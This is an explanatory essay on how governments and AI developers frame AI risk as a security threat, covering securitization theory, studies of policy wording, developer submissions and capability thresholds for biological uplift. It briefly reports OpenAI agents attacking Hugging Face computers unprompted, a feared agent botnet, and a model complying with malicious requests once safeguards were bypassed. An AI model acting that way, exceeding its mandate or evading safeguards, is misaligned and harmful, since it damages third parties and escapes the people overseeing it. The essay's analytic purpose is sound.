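# How governments and developers frame AI risk as a security threat

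## What does it mean to frame AI risk as a security threat?

Framing AI risk as a security threat means describing the possible harms of artificial intelligence in the terms that states use for enemies, weapons and attacks. AI harms can also be described in other terms, such as product-safety law when a model gives bad medical advice, or labour policy when a model displaces clerks. Governments and developers use security language mostly for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and for a few severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, attacks on computer networks and loss of human control. The choice of terms matters because governments claim powers in the name of security that they would struggle to claim on other grounds.

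Since the late 1980s, international relations scholars have studied how people came to describe migration, epidemics and climate change as security threats. Their central concept is securitization, the process by which people come to treat an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures.

### The parts of a securitization

Baele and Thomson's chapter *Securitization Theory* describes securitization as a process in which an actor declares a threat to the survival of something people value, an audience accepts the claim, and measures outside normal political procedure become legitimate. Ole Wæver sketched the idea in a 1989 working paper. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, developed it into a full theory. Colleagues named the approach the Copenhagen School, after the city where it began.

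In an invented example, a minister tells parliament that terrorists could use a frontier model to make a pathogen, that thousands of citizens could die, and that the government therefore needs the power to stop any model's release by order, without a hearing. The minister is the securitizing actor, and misuse of the model is the threat. The population is the referent object, the thing said to need protection from the threat. Parliament and the voters are the audience. The power to stop a release by order is the exceptional measure, since a regulator would ordinarily have to give notice, hear the company and face an appeal. A critic can then ask the questions that E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* recommends: security for whom, from what, and by whom?

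Wæver took the mechanism from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people can change things by uttering certain sentences, such as "I bequeath my watch to my brother" in a will. Wæver argued that "this is a security matter" works the same way, because an official who says it claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary. The minister's speech looks like a report about pathogens, but it is also a bid for power. Until the audience agrees, it is only what the theorists call a securitizing move.

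The theory is weakest in its account of that agreement. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) describes the criteria in the 1998 book as vague, because they require an argument to resonate enough to make emergency measures defensible but leave unclear how to measure resonance. A researcher can look for a change in policy instead, but policies change by degrees. Audiences can also disagree with one another. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to win over British public opinion but won the parliamentary vote he needed to act.

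The audience is harder to identify when the referent object is larger. If the minister says that the model endangers humanity and not merely the nation, the speech is an attempt at macrosecuritization, which is securitization with a referent object larger than a state. According to Balzacq and colleagues, Buzan and Wæver regard the relevant audience as very hard to identify in their later work on this idea, which is plausible because no parliament represents all of humanity.

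The Copenhagen School generally preferred desecuritization, the return of an issue from emergency mode to ordinary bargaining, because its members thought securitization narrows debate and strengthens those who already hold power. Other scholars find this view too gloomy. Rita Floyd has drawn up criteria for when securitization would be morally right, and Paul Roe argues that critics exaggerate the damage. Stefan Elbe's work on HIV/AIDS partly supports both sides. He argues that security language can bring a disease attention and money, but that it also pushes the response away from civil society and towards soldiers and intelligence services.

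### Routine work and the logic of risk

Much of what the Paris School studies involves no speech. Its scholars, who draw on Pierre Bourdieu and Michel Foucault, hold that people also make security through routine administrative work. Didier Bigo writes about "insecurity professionals", the police officers, border guards and intelligence officers who came to treat migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking as a single continuum. Thierry Balzacq found that connections between European Union databases extended this group's reach and turned some of the officials who used them into security professionals. Basaran showed that airport waiting zones, which look like an exceptional measure, often rest on ordinary laws. An issue can therefore be securitized without emergency powers. Balzacq and colleagues add that having academics and other experts in such a field is generally enough to give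 its output scientific legitimacy.

In a Paris School version of the AI example, a ministry adds "advanced AI" to a standing register of national threats without any statement from the minister. An official designs a form on which developers must report their systems' dangerous abilities, and a team of testers assembles to fill it in. After some years, most experts on the subject work in security.

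Another amendment, in Olaf Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), separates claims about risk from claims about security. Corry was responding to writers who held that risk had in effect become the new security, a way to make exceptional measures permanent and to aim them at merely hypothetical dangers. He used "riskification" to mean presenting an issue as a set of possible future harms that call for continuous management, with no immediate enemy or emergency. Gaan summarizes the distinction by saying that threat-based security deals with the direct causes of harm, and risk-based security with the conditions that make harm possible. A regulator riskifies AI, for example, by saying that better models will someday make it easier for somebody to build a pathogen, and that developers should therefore test every new model.

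| | What it claims | What it demands | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat logic (securitization) | An identifiable enemy or cause endangers the survival of something valued | Urgent action to block it | Exceptional measures outside normal procedure |
| Risk logic (riskification) | Present conditions make future harms possible | Long-term precaution and monitoring | Standing programmes of testing, profiling and safeguards, with no declared emergency |
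| Ordinary politics | People disagree about a problem and what to do about it | Debate and bargaining | Laws and budgets that opponents can contest and reverse |

Riskification sounds milder and usually calls for milder powers. But it has no natural end, because it targets a condition that makes harm possible rather than an enemy who can surrender. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) draws on Louise Amoore's work on pre-emption to argue that once officials treat the unknown as a sign of risk, the burden of proof moves from those who want to act to those who want to wait.

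In risk logic, a risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its size. A one-in-10,000 chance each year that a million people die has the same average death toll as the certainty that 100 people die each year, yet few governments would treat the two alike. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a decision-maker is willing to accept, and no measurement can determine what it should be.

A threat model is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and with what help from an AI system. In the minister's threat model, a terrorist group with access to a frontier model would buy materials, grow the pathogen, and release it. Uplift is how much the system increases someone's ability to cause harm. If the group would succeed one time in 100 with textbooks and a search engine, and three times in 100 with the model, the uplift can be reported as two percentage points or as a tripling.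 A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's or regulator's rules require stronger safeguards. Setting one requires choosing that level and building a test that shows whether a model has reached it.

### How a tool can help to produce the risk it measures

The design of an assessment tool affects what its users find, sometimes a great deal. *Riskification and the production of threat* (Aanonsen and Augestad Knudsen, 2025) compares two cases from outside AI. One is the risk assessment in Prevent, the British programme that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists. The other is EINSTEIN, a system the US government used to detect intruders in its civilian agencies' networks.

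Channel, the part of Prevent that works with individuals, long relied on a form called the Vulnerability Assessment Framework. Its 22 indicators came directly from a tool that the prison and probation service had developed after 2006 to assess convicted terrorism offenders, based on studies of such offenders. Channel applied the indicators to people who had mostly committed no crime, many of them very young. Of the nearly 7,000 people referred to Prevent in the year to 2023, about 63% were under 20 and 39% were under 16. The indicators include feelings of grievance, a need for identity and belonging, a desire for excitement, and being at a transitional time of life, and almost any fifteen-year-old would probably show at least one of these.

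Part of the difficulty is that a list of traits shared by convicted terrorists does not show how many harmless people have the same traits. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten out of 10,000 referred people would go on to commit an offence, and that an indicator fits nine of those ten and 30% of everyone else. Assessors would mark 3,006 people, of whom nine are dangerous. The other 2,997 would have a file recording a vulnerability to radicalisation. If they never offend, officials can count them as successes, and nobody can easily show otherwise. The tool therefore helps to produce the risk, because the people it marks add to the caseload and to the apparent need for the programme.

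Aanonsen reports that practitioners find such tools useful and that different assessors tend to agree. But the tools are difficult to validate properly because terrorism offences are rare and independent researchers generally cannot get the data. Agreement between assessors is weak evidence that a tool works if they all use the same ill-suited list. After a 2023 review criticised excessive attention to vulnerability, the government switched to the word "susceptibility" and renamed the form, though the practical effect is uncertain.

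EINSTEIN began in 2003 as a monitor of network traffic. Its second version, from 2008–09, compared traffic with signatures (stored patterns of known malicious activity) and generated about 30,000 alerts on a typical day for staff to evaluate. As in Prevent, someone decides beforehand what danger looks like. The third version, which the government announced around 2013, was to add anomaly detection, in which software flags departures from the usual pattern in the data and analysts then work out whether they are attacks. The paper calls the Prevent approach "meaning-making", because the threat is defined before the search, and anomaly detection "sense-making", because the threat is defined afterwards.

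The contrast is good evidence of how officials wanted to detect threats, but weaker evidence of how they actually detected them. The Department of Homeland Security described its work without signatures as a set of pilots, and in 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that EINSTEIN had limited ability to identify threats from anomalies.

Aanonsen and Augestad Knudsen conclude from the two cases that the production of insecurity "has little to do with real or imagined risk" and arises from a particular arrangement of social, political and technological relations.

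### Telling a framing from a fact

The paper's own evidence contradicts the strongest version of that conclusion. In 2020 the US government discovered the SolarWinds breach, an intrusion into federal networks that EINSTEIN had missed. The configuration of the sensors had not produced that danger, since the intruders were inside while the sensors registered nothing. Thomas Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, said afterwards that EINSTEIN "wasn't designed properly", a complaint that makes sense only if there was a real intrusion for a better design to detect. Aanonsen also notes that intrusion detection gets rapid feedback, which connects it to real attacks and lets engineers keep recalibrating it.

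A narrower claim is much easier to defend, namely that what officials count as a risk, whom they watch and how early they step in all depend on the design of the tool. The Prevent half of the comparison supports this well, and "production" may mean no more than this. Even so, "little to do with" is too strong for EINSTEIN, and two cases are not enough to establish a general law about insecurity.

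The general objection is that people can construct a category that still describes a real danger. Doctors chose the threshold for diagnosing high blood pressure, and committees have since moved it, but high blood pressure causes strokes wherever the threshold is set. Floyd defines an objective existential threat as one that endangers survival whether or not anyone has realised it. E-International Relations' *Climate Change, Environmental Security Studies and the Morality of Climate Security* applies this definition to large-scale climate change. *Regimes of Fractured Objectivity*, a preprint on technological risk, takes a position in between, treating objective safety metrics as a useful fiction that works tolerably well for most technologies because people can bound the uncertainties.

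Past cases show that the way leaders present a threat reveals little about whether it is real. Baele and Thomson treat Covid-19 as close to a textbook case of securitization, in which Emmanuel Macron declared France to be "at war" and other leaders used similar language while imposing curfews and lockdowns. The virus was real, and it also killed people in Sweden, where the government resisted such language. Balzacq and colleagues recall that George W. Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had a ready stock of weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors later found no such stock. In both cases, a leader warned of a grave danger to the nation and a large audience believed the warning.

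The two questions therefore need different evidence. Researchers can learn how a claim came to count as security knowledge by reading speeches, forms and budgets, and tracing who made the claim, who accepted it and what powers followed. Testing whether the claim is true requires evidence that the framing could not have produced, such as outcomes recorded independently of the tool, or a comparison group (for instance, people with the same traits who were never referred). The evidence is stronger if the test could have contradicted the claim, and if the finding holds when a different team changes the cut-off. Prevent's tools do badly by these standards, so their findings are unproven, though not necessarily false. Intrusion detection does better because investigators can examine a breached network whether or not an alarm went off.

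The speech and the vote in parliament are not evidence for or against the minister's claim about the pathogen. A trial would provide some evidence. Researchers could give two comparable groups of novices the same laboratory tasks, let only one group use the model, and compare how far each group gets. Even if the model makes no difference, the minister may well keep the power to stop releases.

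## How do governments and developers describe AI as a security matter?

Officials and executives have published many reports, orders and essays that present AI as a security problem. Three research teams have analysed the wording of such texts. Their results concern how claims about AI come to sound like security knowledge, not whether the claims are true.

### Threat words and risk words in Washington

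In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) studied 25 US texts from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press (CNN and the New York Times). They labelled passages in each text with 30 codes, such as "militarization", "regulation" and "adversary". They based the first codes on securitization theory and added others after a first round of reading. They then counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together.

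The coding was meant to distinguish threat logic, which focuses on enemies and emergencies, from the slower logic of risk management. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of codings in a report by the National Security Commission on AI, a body that advised the president and Congress, but 1.60% in Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. "Regulation" made up 3.34% of codings in the report and 20.32% in the order. The commission referred to China 696 times. In the order, "risk" accounted for 42.24% of codings.

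Across all 25 texts, "regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" seven times and with "adversary" once. "Militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times, but it also appeared with "risk" 27 times and with "threat" 11 times, so the vocabularies of risk and threat overlap a good deal. Two of the texts, including a 2024 speech by Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, framed AI as neither a risk nor a threat and treated it as ordinary politics.

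Scientists and technical organisations mostly described humanity as what was in danger, which makes their statements attempts at macrosecuritization. The best known is a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety in 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Exceptions include Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness", which described the "free world" as in danger from rivals such as China.

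The highest percentage in the study shows a weakness of the method. A report by the Congressional Research Service, which writes background briefings for members of Congress, scored 43.7% for "militarization", about four times the commission's figure. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read this as an even stronger emphasis on immediate threats. But the report is titled *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, and a briefing on military AI will be full of military words even if its author isn't calling for any action. The commission also had national security in its name and remit. The percentages may mostly reflect the subject each body had to write about. That would fit the researchers' view that an institution's mandate shapes its language, but it would be a much less interesting finding than two bodies seeing the same problem differently.

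The coding also depends on judgement, and the article reports no check on whether a second reader would have assigned the same codes. Texts with threat logic came mostly from Donald Trump's first term and texts with risk logic mostly from Biden's, but the article calls this contrast inconclusive because it has too few documents. It is less cautious in concluding that a risk-based approach leads to more lasting cooperation. It argues for this at some length, but the coding does not measure cooperation.

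### Three meanings of "safety"

Governments that all promise "safe AI" may mean different things by it. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) maps which words occur near each other in official texts from the European Union, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025. "Safety" is closest to "health" in the EU texts, "robustness" in the US texts and "stability" in the Chinese texts. Guo and Zhang infer that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the US as an engineering system to optimise, and China as infrastructure that the state must keep stable.

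Their measure of closeness is normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. Software moves a window 15 words long through the text, one word at a time, and notes which words each window contains. If two words had nothing to do with each other, they would still share some windows by chance. NPMI compares the number of windows they actually share with the number expected by chance, and puts the result on a scale from −1 (never together) through 0 (as often as chance predicts) to 1 (always together). If P(x) is the share of windows that contain word x, and P(x,y) the share that contain both words, then:

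NPMI = log₂[ P(x,y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y)) ] ÷ −log₂ P(x,y)

For the US, for example, the published scores imply about 2,000 windows in total. "Safety" appears in 280 of them, or 14%, and "robustness" in 15. By chance, "safety" would appear in about two of those 15 windows, but it appears in 14, nearly seven times as many. The logarithm of that ratio is 2.75. Dividing it by 7.17, the formula's denominator, gives the published score of 0.383.

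However, any single mention of a word falls inside 15 successive windows. Fifteen windows therefore mean that "robustness" occurs once in the entire US corpus. The same arithmetic, applied to the other two results, gives this comparison:

| Texts | Closest word to "safety" | NPMI | Mentions of that word | Shared windows expected by chance | Shared windows found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | health | 0.517 | 83 | 213 | 715 |
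| US | robustness | 0.383 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| China | stability | 0.242 | about 9 | 50 | 128 |

The claim that American officials understand safety as robustness rests on one sentence. The second-ranked word, "reliability", also occurs only once, quite possibly in the same sentence. Among more frequent words, "harm" is a better candidate for the US. It occurs 72 times and shares 147 windows with "safety", compared with about 91 expected by chance. An American vocabulary of safety and harm would not especially resemble the vocabulary of engineering.

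The EU result holds up much better, although it may be largely due to one phrase, since the EU's AI Act repeatedly lists health, safety and fundamental rights together. It is also the result that Guo and Zhang did not predict. They hypothesized "robustness" and "reliability" for the US, "stability" and "society" for China, and "fundamental rights" and "market" for the EU. "Fundamental rights" ranked eighth for the EU, but they still report strong support for their EU hypothesis, partly because of other measures.

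The researchers named the words they expected in advance, which is normally good practice, but this is less reassuring here because they also built the dictionary of terms that the software recognised, including more than 200 policy terms for Chinese. The 49 terms in their US appendix add up to about 1,900 mentions, nearly all of the roughly 2,000 words that the window moved across. They therefore seem to have cut the texts down to a chosen vocabulary before counting. If so, 15 words could span a whole page of the original instead of the single clause they intended. There are also signs of processing errors. The term "high_risk" has 440 mentions in one EU table, but the list of words near "safety" has two separate entries for it, with one mention each.

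Translation also complicates the Chinese result. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so its neighbours will include words that English speakers would put next to "security". Guo and Zhang present the merged meaning as a sign of the Chinese state's outlook, but some of it comes from the language itself.

The paper argues more broadly that the three governments regulate fundamentally different things under the same name, so technical adjustments cannot align their rules. Even perfect word counts would not establish this, because two regulators can write about safety in different words and still run the same test on the same model. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts record an ideal of governance, which officials may not follow in practice.

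Both studies of policy language are also dated, because a main US text in each is Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump's replacement order refers to American leadership and barriers to it. Both studies examine only texts, so they can identify securitizing moves but not whether an audience accepted them or what anyone did afterwards. In April 2025 the White House (2025) published more than 10,000 public comments on its planned AI strategy. Researchers could get a better sample by drawing texts from these at random and giving them to several independent coders.

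### Three stories about the future

People also argue about AI risk in terms other than security. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three groups through one text each. For those who fear human extinction, it uses *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligent AI. For accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, it uses the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. For critics of present-day harms such as surveillance and racial bias, it uses the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The paper compares what future each text describes, who wins and loses, what role science plays, and how much people can still change.

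Of the three, MIRI's text comes closest to textbook securitization. It says that misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity, that little time remains, and that governments need a global "off switch" for AI development. Andreessen also identifies an enemy, but his is stagnation and the regulators he blames for it. DAIR attributes the harm to existing institutions and insists that people have the right to refuse a technology altogether.

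Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three manifestos present the future as fixed unless people adopt the author's own remedy, and that this narrows the policies governments will consider. The texts do follow this pattern, but "deterministic" seems too harsh a word for it. A doctor who says that an infection will kill the patient without antibiotics is making a conditional claim, and whether she is right depends on the infection. DAIR explicitly says in its text that people can reshape or reject AI, yet Oldenburg and Papyshev still classify the text as deterministic. They find similar assumptions in several governments' AI strategies but acknowledge that they have not shown how such ideas reach policymakers. Because the study covers only one text per group, it is best read as a close comparison of three manifestos.

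### What developers say is under threat

Developers often address governments directly, and their language varies with the occasion. In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for proposals for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission, sent by Lehane (2025), begins with a line from Trump's executive order about America's "global dominance". According to MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025), the company warned that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. It wanted "American-led AI" to prevail over "CCP-led AI", meaning AI led by the Chinese Communist Party. It urged the government to consider banning Chinese models and asked that copyright law's fair-use doctrine apply to AI. OpenAI's public summary (2025) used gentler language, stressing people's freedom to access and benefit from AI.

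Anthropic answered the same request in a different tone. In *OpenAI 11 America Action Plan*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's text jingoistic from its first paragraph. He found Anthropic's proposals thoughtful but modest, and disliked how far they sidelined existential risk. Anthropic is known for warning about catastrophe, but had apparently decided that this was the wrong audience for such warnings.

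Anthropic uses threat language freely when it writes about chips. *Securing America's Compute Advantage*, a comment on export rules, calls chip smuggling to China a "major threat" and the offshoring of chip production a "strategic vulnerability". *2028* (May 2026), another Anthropic paper, goes much further. It describes one future in which democracies set the rules for AI and another in which the Chinese Communist Party has caught up and uses AI for automated repression and military advantage. To secure the first future, Anthropic wants tighter export controls on chips, faster adoption of AI in democracies, and action against distillation, which here means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model without permission. Anthropic says these steps might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

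The paper also argues for the lead on safety grounds. If American and Chinese companies are nearly level, it says, they will feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful, citing a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for US models.

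In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI models more capable (Amodei, 2026). One of his reasons was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, which could make progress too fast for people to control. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

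The Anthropic co-founder's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like that of employees. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says none of this means halting model training. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the US and its allies, and he supported chip controls and measures against model theft.

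The essay therefore uses both threat logic and risk logic. It follows threat logic in presenting China as an adversary to be kept behind by trade restrictions. The embedded evaluators belong to risk logic, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, a routine form of regulation. The agreement among companies falls between the two. Competitors are not normally allowed to agree to slow down together, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that the plan would need a waiver from antitrust law. Such a waiver would be an exceptional measure in the theory's sense.

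| Actor and text | What is threatened | By whom or what | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, 2019 | US security and strategic position | China | Military and defence measures |
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | National security, including biotechnology, computer networks and infrastructure | Unsafe or misused AI systems, with no single enemy | Developers of the largest models must report on training and test results |
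| Trump's executive order, 2025 | American leadership in AI | Barriers to development, in a race with other countries | Removal of those barriers |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | American leadership in AI | "CCP-led AI" | Possible ban on Chinese models; fair use for AI |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Democracies and the balance of power | The Chinese Communist Party | Chip controls, action against distillation, a lead of 12 to 24 months |
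| Amodei, September 2026 | Human control of AI, the internet, the economy | Misaligned AI agents; a commercial race; authoritarian states | Embedded evaluators, an agreed pace, attempted coordination with China |

Two years before the essay, Werner (2024) argued in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that AI companies were moving from talk of benefiting humanity to talk of rivalry with China. The 2025 submissions fit that description well, but Amodei's essay fits it only partly, because the danger that worries him most there comes from the industry's own models. He still invoked the rivalry in a sequel two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states must not build AI first. The sequel also outlined a US law with "speed limits" on self-improvement.

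The reaction to the September essay shows that an audience can accept part of a security claim and reject the rest. The New Indian Express reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours. Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" but said that whoever wins AI wins, so he accepted the claim about the rival and dismissed the danger from the technology. Chinese state media rejected the claim about the rival. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology.

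### Commercial interest

Most of these remedies would help the companies that propose them. A ban on Chinese models would remove competitors from OpenAI's home market, and fair use would lower its legal risk. Chip controls and action against distillation hold back Anthropic's rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slower pace. A slowdown that applies to every company may suit the one in the lead. The scientist Yann LeCun and Trump's adviser David Sacks had already accused Anthropic of stoking fear to influence regulation, which LeCun said would disadvantage open models. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei rejected the charge and that Anthropic had a US defence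 contract worth up to $200 million.

These are good reasons to check the companies' claims against independent evidence, but they do not refute them, since a company can profit from a warning that is true. Even Werner, who thinks commercial motives explain much of the talk about China, grants that Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI seem deeply convinced that the danger lies in an adversary developing advanced AI first. Critics have interests as well. The Global Times speaks for the Chinese government, which the chip controls target. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded their study and whose purpose depends on people taking such risks seriously.

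Some of the developers' claims hold up well when checked. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face and published its findings, so the evidence for it does not depend on Amodei's word. The 94% figure comes from a government agency, which is a better source than a competitor's own test, although the agency belongs to one side of the rivalry.

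The claim about a Chinese lead is weaker. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the grave danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would count for so little. Anthropic's *2028* offers a partial answer. It argues that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software weaknesses by itself, the Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure. This is a plausible route to harm in computer security, but it does not show that a lead of some months would decide the balance of power, and the request for a 12-to-24-month lead depends mainly on that claim.

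Karpf has a different objection, which would hold even if every factual claim were true. He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse and is willing to assume that Amodei is sincere, but he disputes that the industry should police itself. Amodei's plan partly addresses this objection by putting outsiders inside the companies and asking governments to make that compulsory, but competitors would still negotiate among themselves the limit on how fast they develop AI.

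The prediction about the botnet is the hardest to assess. Amodei presents it as a personal worry and does not explain how he arrived at the figure of 6 to 12 months. A year without such an attack would not prove him wrong, because he says only that a swarm could be capable of one, and capable systems may never attempt it. A more direct test would be to release a swarm of agents on a simulated network and see how far it gets.

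## How does a threat model turn assumptions into a finding?

When an AI developer announces that its new model is "below the threshold" for biological weapons, that finding depends on the developer's choices as well as its test results. The developer had to choose a harm, an actor, a baseline without the model, a path to the harm, a test to represent that path, a threshold, and a response for models that reach it. Most of these choices have a reasonable alternative, and some of the alternatives would reverse the finding.

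In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether its new model would help a novice carry out a biological attack. It divides the attack into planning, laboratory work and release, and assumes that the novice must succeed at all three. Without the model, the novice has a 50% chance of succeeding at planning, then a 5% chance at the laboratory work, then a 10% chance at release. Multiplying these gives a 0.25% chance of a successful attack. The model raises the chance at planning to 90% and makes no difference to the other stages, so the total rises to 0.45%, which is 1.8 times the original chance. The developer's rules require stronger safeguards if the chance at least doubles, so it announces that the model is below the threshold.

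### The choices, step by step

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that ties capability thresholds to safeguards. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set the companies' wording side by side, and it differs on several of these choices. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

| Threshold | Who gets help | Compared with what | To do what |
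|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Not stated | Obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI, High | Novices | The tools available in 2021 | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | "Reference scenarios" | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
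| Anthropic, CB-2 (February 2026 wording) | For example, expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Not stated | Obtain and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model can do the work alone | Not stated | Develop a highly dangerous new threat |

Most of these thresholds concern catastrophes, but California's frontier AI law, SB 53, starts much lower, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. In the invented example, killing 50 people would be easier than killing a million, so the novice's chance at release might be 30% instead of 10%. The model would then raise the total from 0.75% to 1.35%. It would add three times as many expected successful attacks as before, but the ratio would still be 1.8, so the announcement would stay the same.

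Assuming a different actor can change the finding more. Suppose an expert team already has chances of 95%, 50% and 40%, or 19% in total, and the model raises the first to 98%. The team's total becomes 19.6%, only 1.03 times as high, so by the developer's measure the model hardly helps experts. But the team's chance has risen by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the novice. Which increase matters more depends on how many novices and experts would try, and tests of the model can't measure that.

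OpenAI compares its models with the tools people had in 2021. A developer could instead compare them with the tools people have now, including competitors' models, which tends to make a new model look safer. If today's tools already give the novice an 80% chance at planning, the new model's 90% is only 1.125 times as high. But five such improvements in a row would take the novice from 50% to 90% without any single release coming near the threshold. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn of this "boiling frog" dynamic in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. A fixed baseline avoids it, but attributes to the new model help that an attacker could already get elsewhere.

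The path determines which kinds of help matter. If every stage has to succeed, the weakest one limits the overall chance of success, however much the model helps with the others. Even perfect planning would only just double the novice's chance, because the laboratory work would still fail 95 times in 100. Anterola and colleagues think that practical skill and physical obstacles do limit attackers at present, but they list research on laboratory automation and biological design software that is weakening these barriers, though none of it demonstrates a complete attack. If the developer's model also raised the chance of success at the laboratory stage from 5% to 10%, the overall chance would be 0.9%, which is 3.6 times the original and well over the threshold.

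Developers cannot test the path itself, so they need a safe substitute. The available tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, and researchers have no agreed test for the later stages. Leaving those stages out has the same effect as assuming that the model gives no help there, and that assumption accounts for the difference between 1.8 and 3.6. Anthropic has run its own trials to measure how much its models help people. These trials come closer to covering the whole path, but outsiders cannot repeat them.

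Before these trials, Anthropic chose a twofold improvement as its signal of concern. Test scores improved by a factor of 1.82 with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and 1.97 with Claude Opus 4.5 that November, but these ratios don't measure the increase in successful attacks. The samples were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so the true value for Opus 4.5 could easily be on either side of 2. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, which may also be noise. The threshold of 2 is convenient but has no obvious connection to how much risk is acceptable, and Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 would both have exceeded a threshold of 1.8.

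Results are often unclear, so a developer also has to decide how to treat doubt. When Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of its policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but those results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

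OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its High threshold, but treated the model as High anyway. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 and CB-1, but not with the higher threshold, CB-2. It found it "less clear" that it could rule out CB-2 for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, yet did not declare the threshold crossed. Developers sometimes state such doubt in their announcements. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote of its coming model Astra that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities".

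The last choice is how to respond when a model reaches a threshold. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI used to say that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Since April 2025, its rules have let it release a model with High capability once safeguards are in place. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis of that change, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do about models at the Critical level. Without a specified response, people can learn from a crossed threshold that something serious has happened, but very little about what comes next.

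The words "below the threshold" don't include any of these assumptions. In a complete announcement for the invented case, the company would say that if a novice has to succeed at three stages in a row, and if the model helps only with planning, then the novice's chance of causing mass deaths is less than twice what it was with the tools of some earlier year, and that it considers this acceptable. Developers explain many of their choices in system cards, the long reports they publish with new models, but anyone who reads only the conclusion gets a yes or a no without the assumptions behind it.

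### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic separates CB-1 from CB-2 by both the harm and the actor. CB-1 covers existing kinds of weapon and the many people with basic training. CB-2 covers new weapons that could do far more damage than any past catastrophe, and the skilled, funded teams that might develop them. An expert team that gets help with a known weapon seems to fit neither description.

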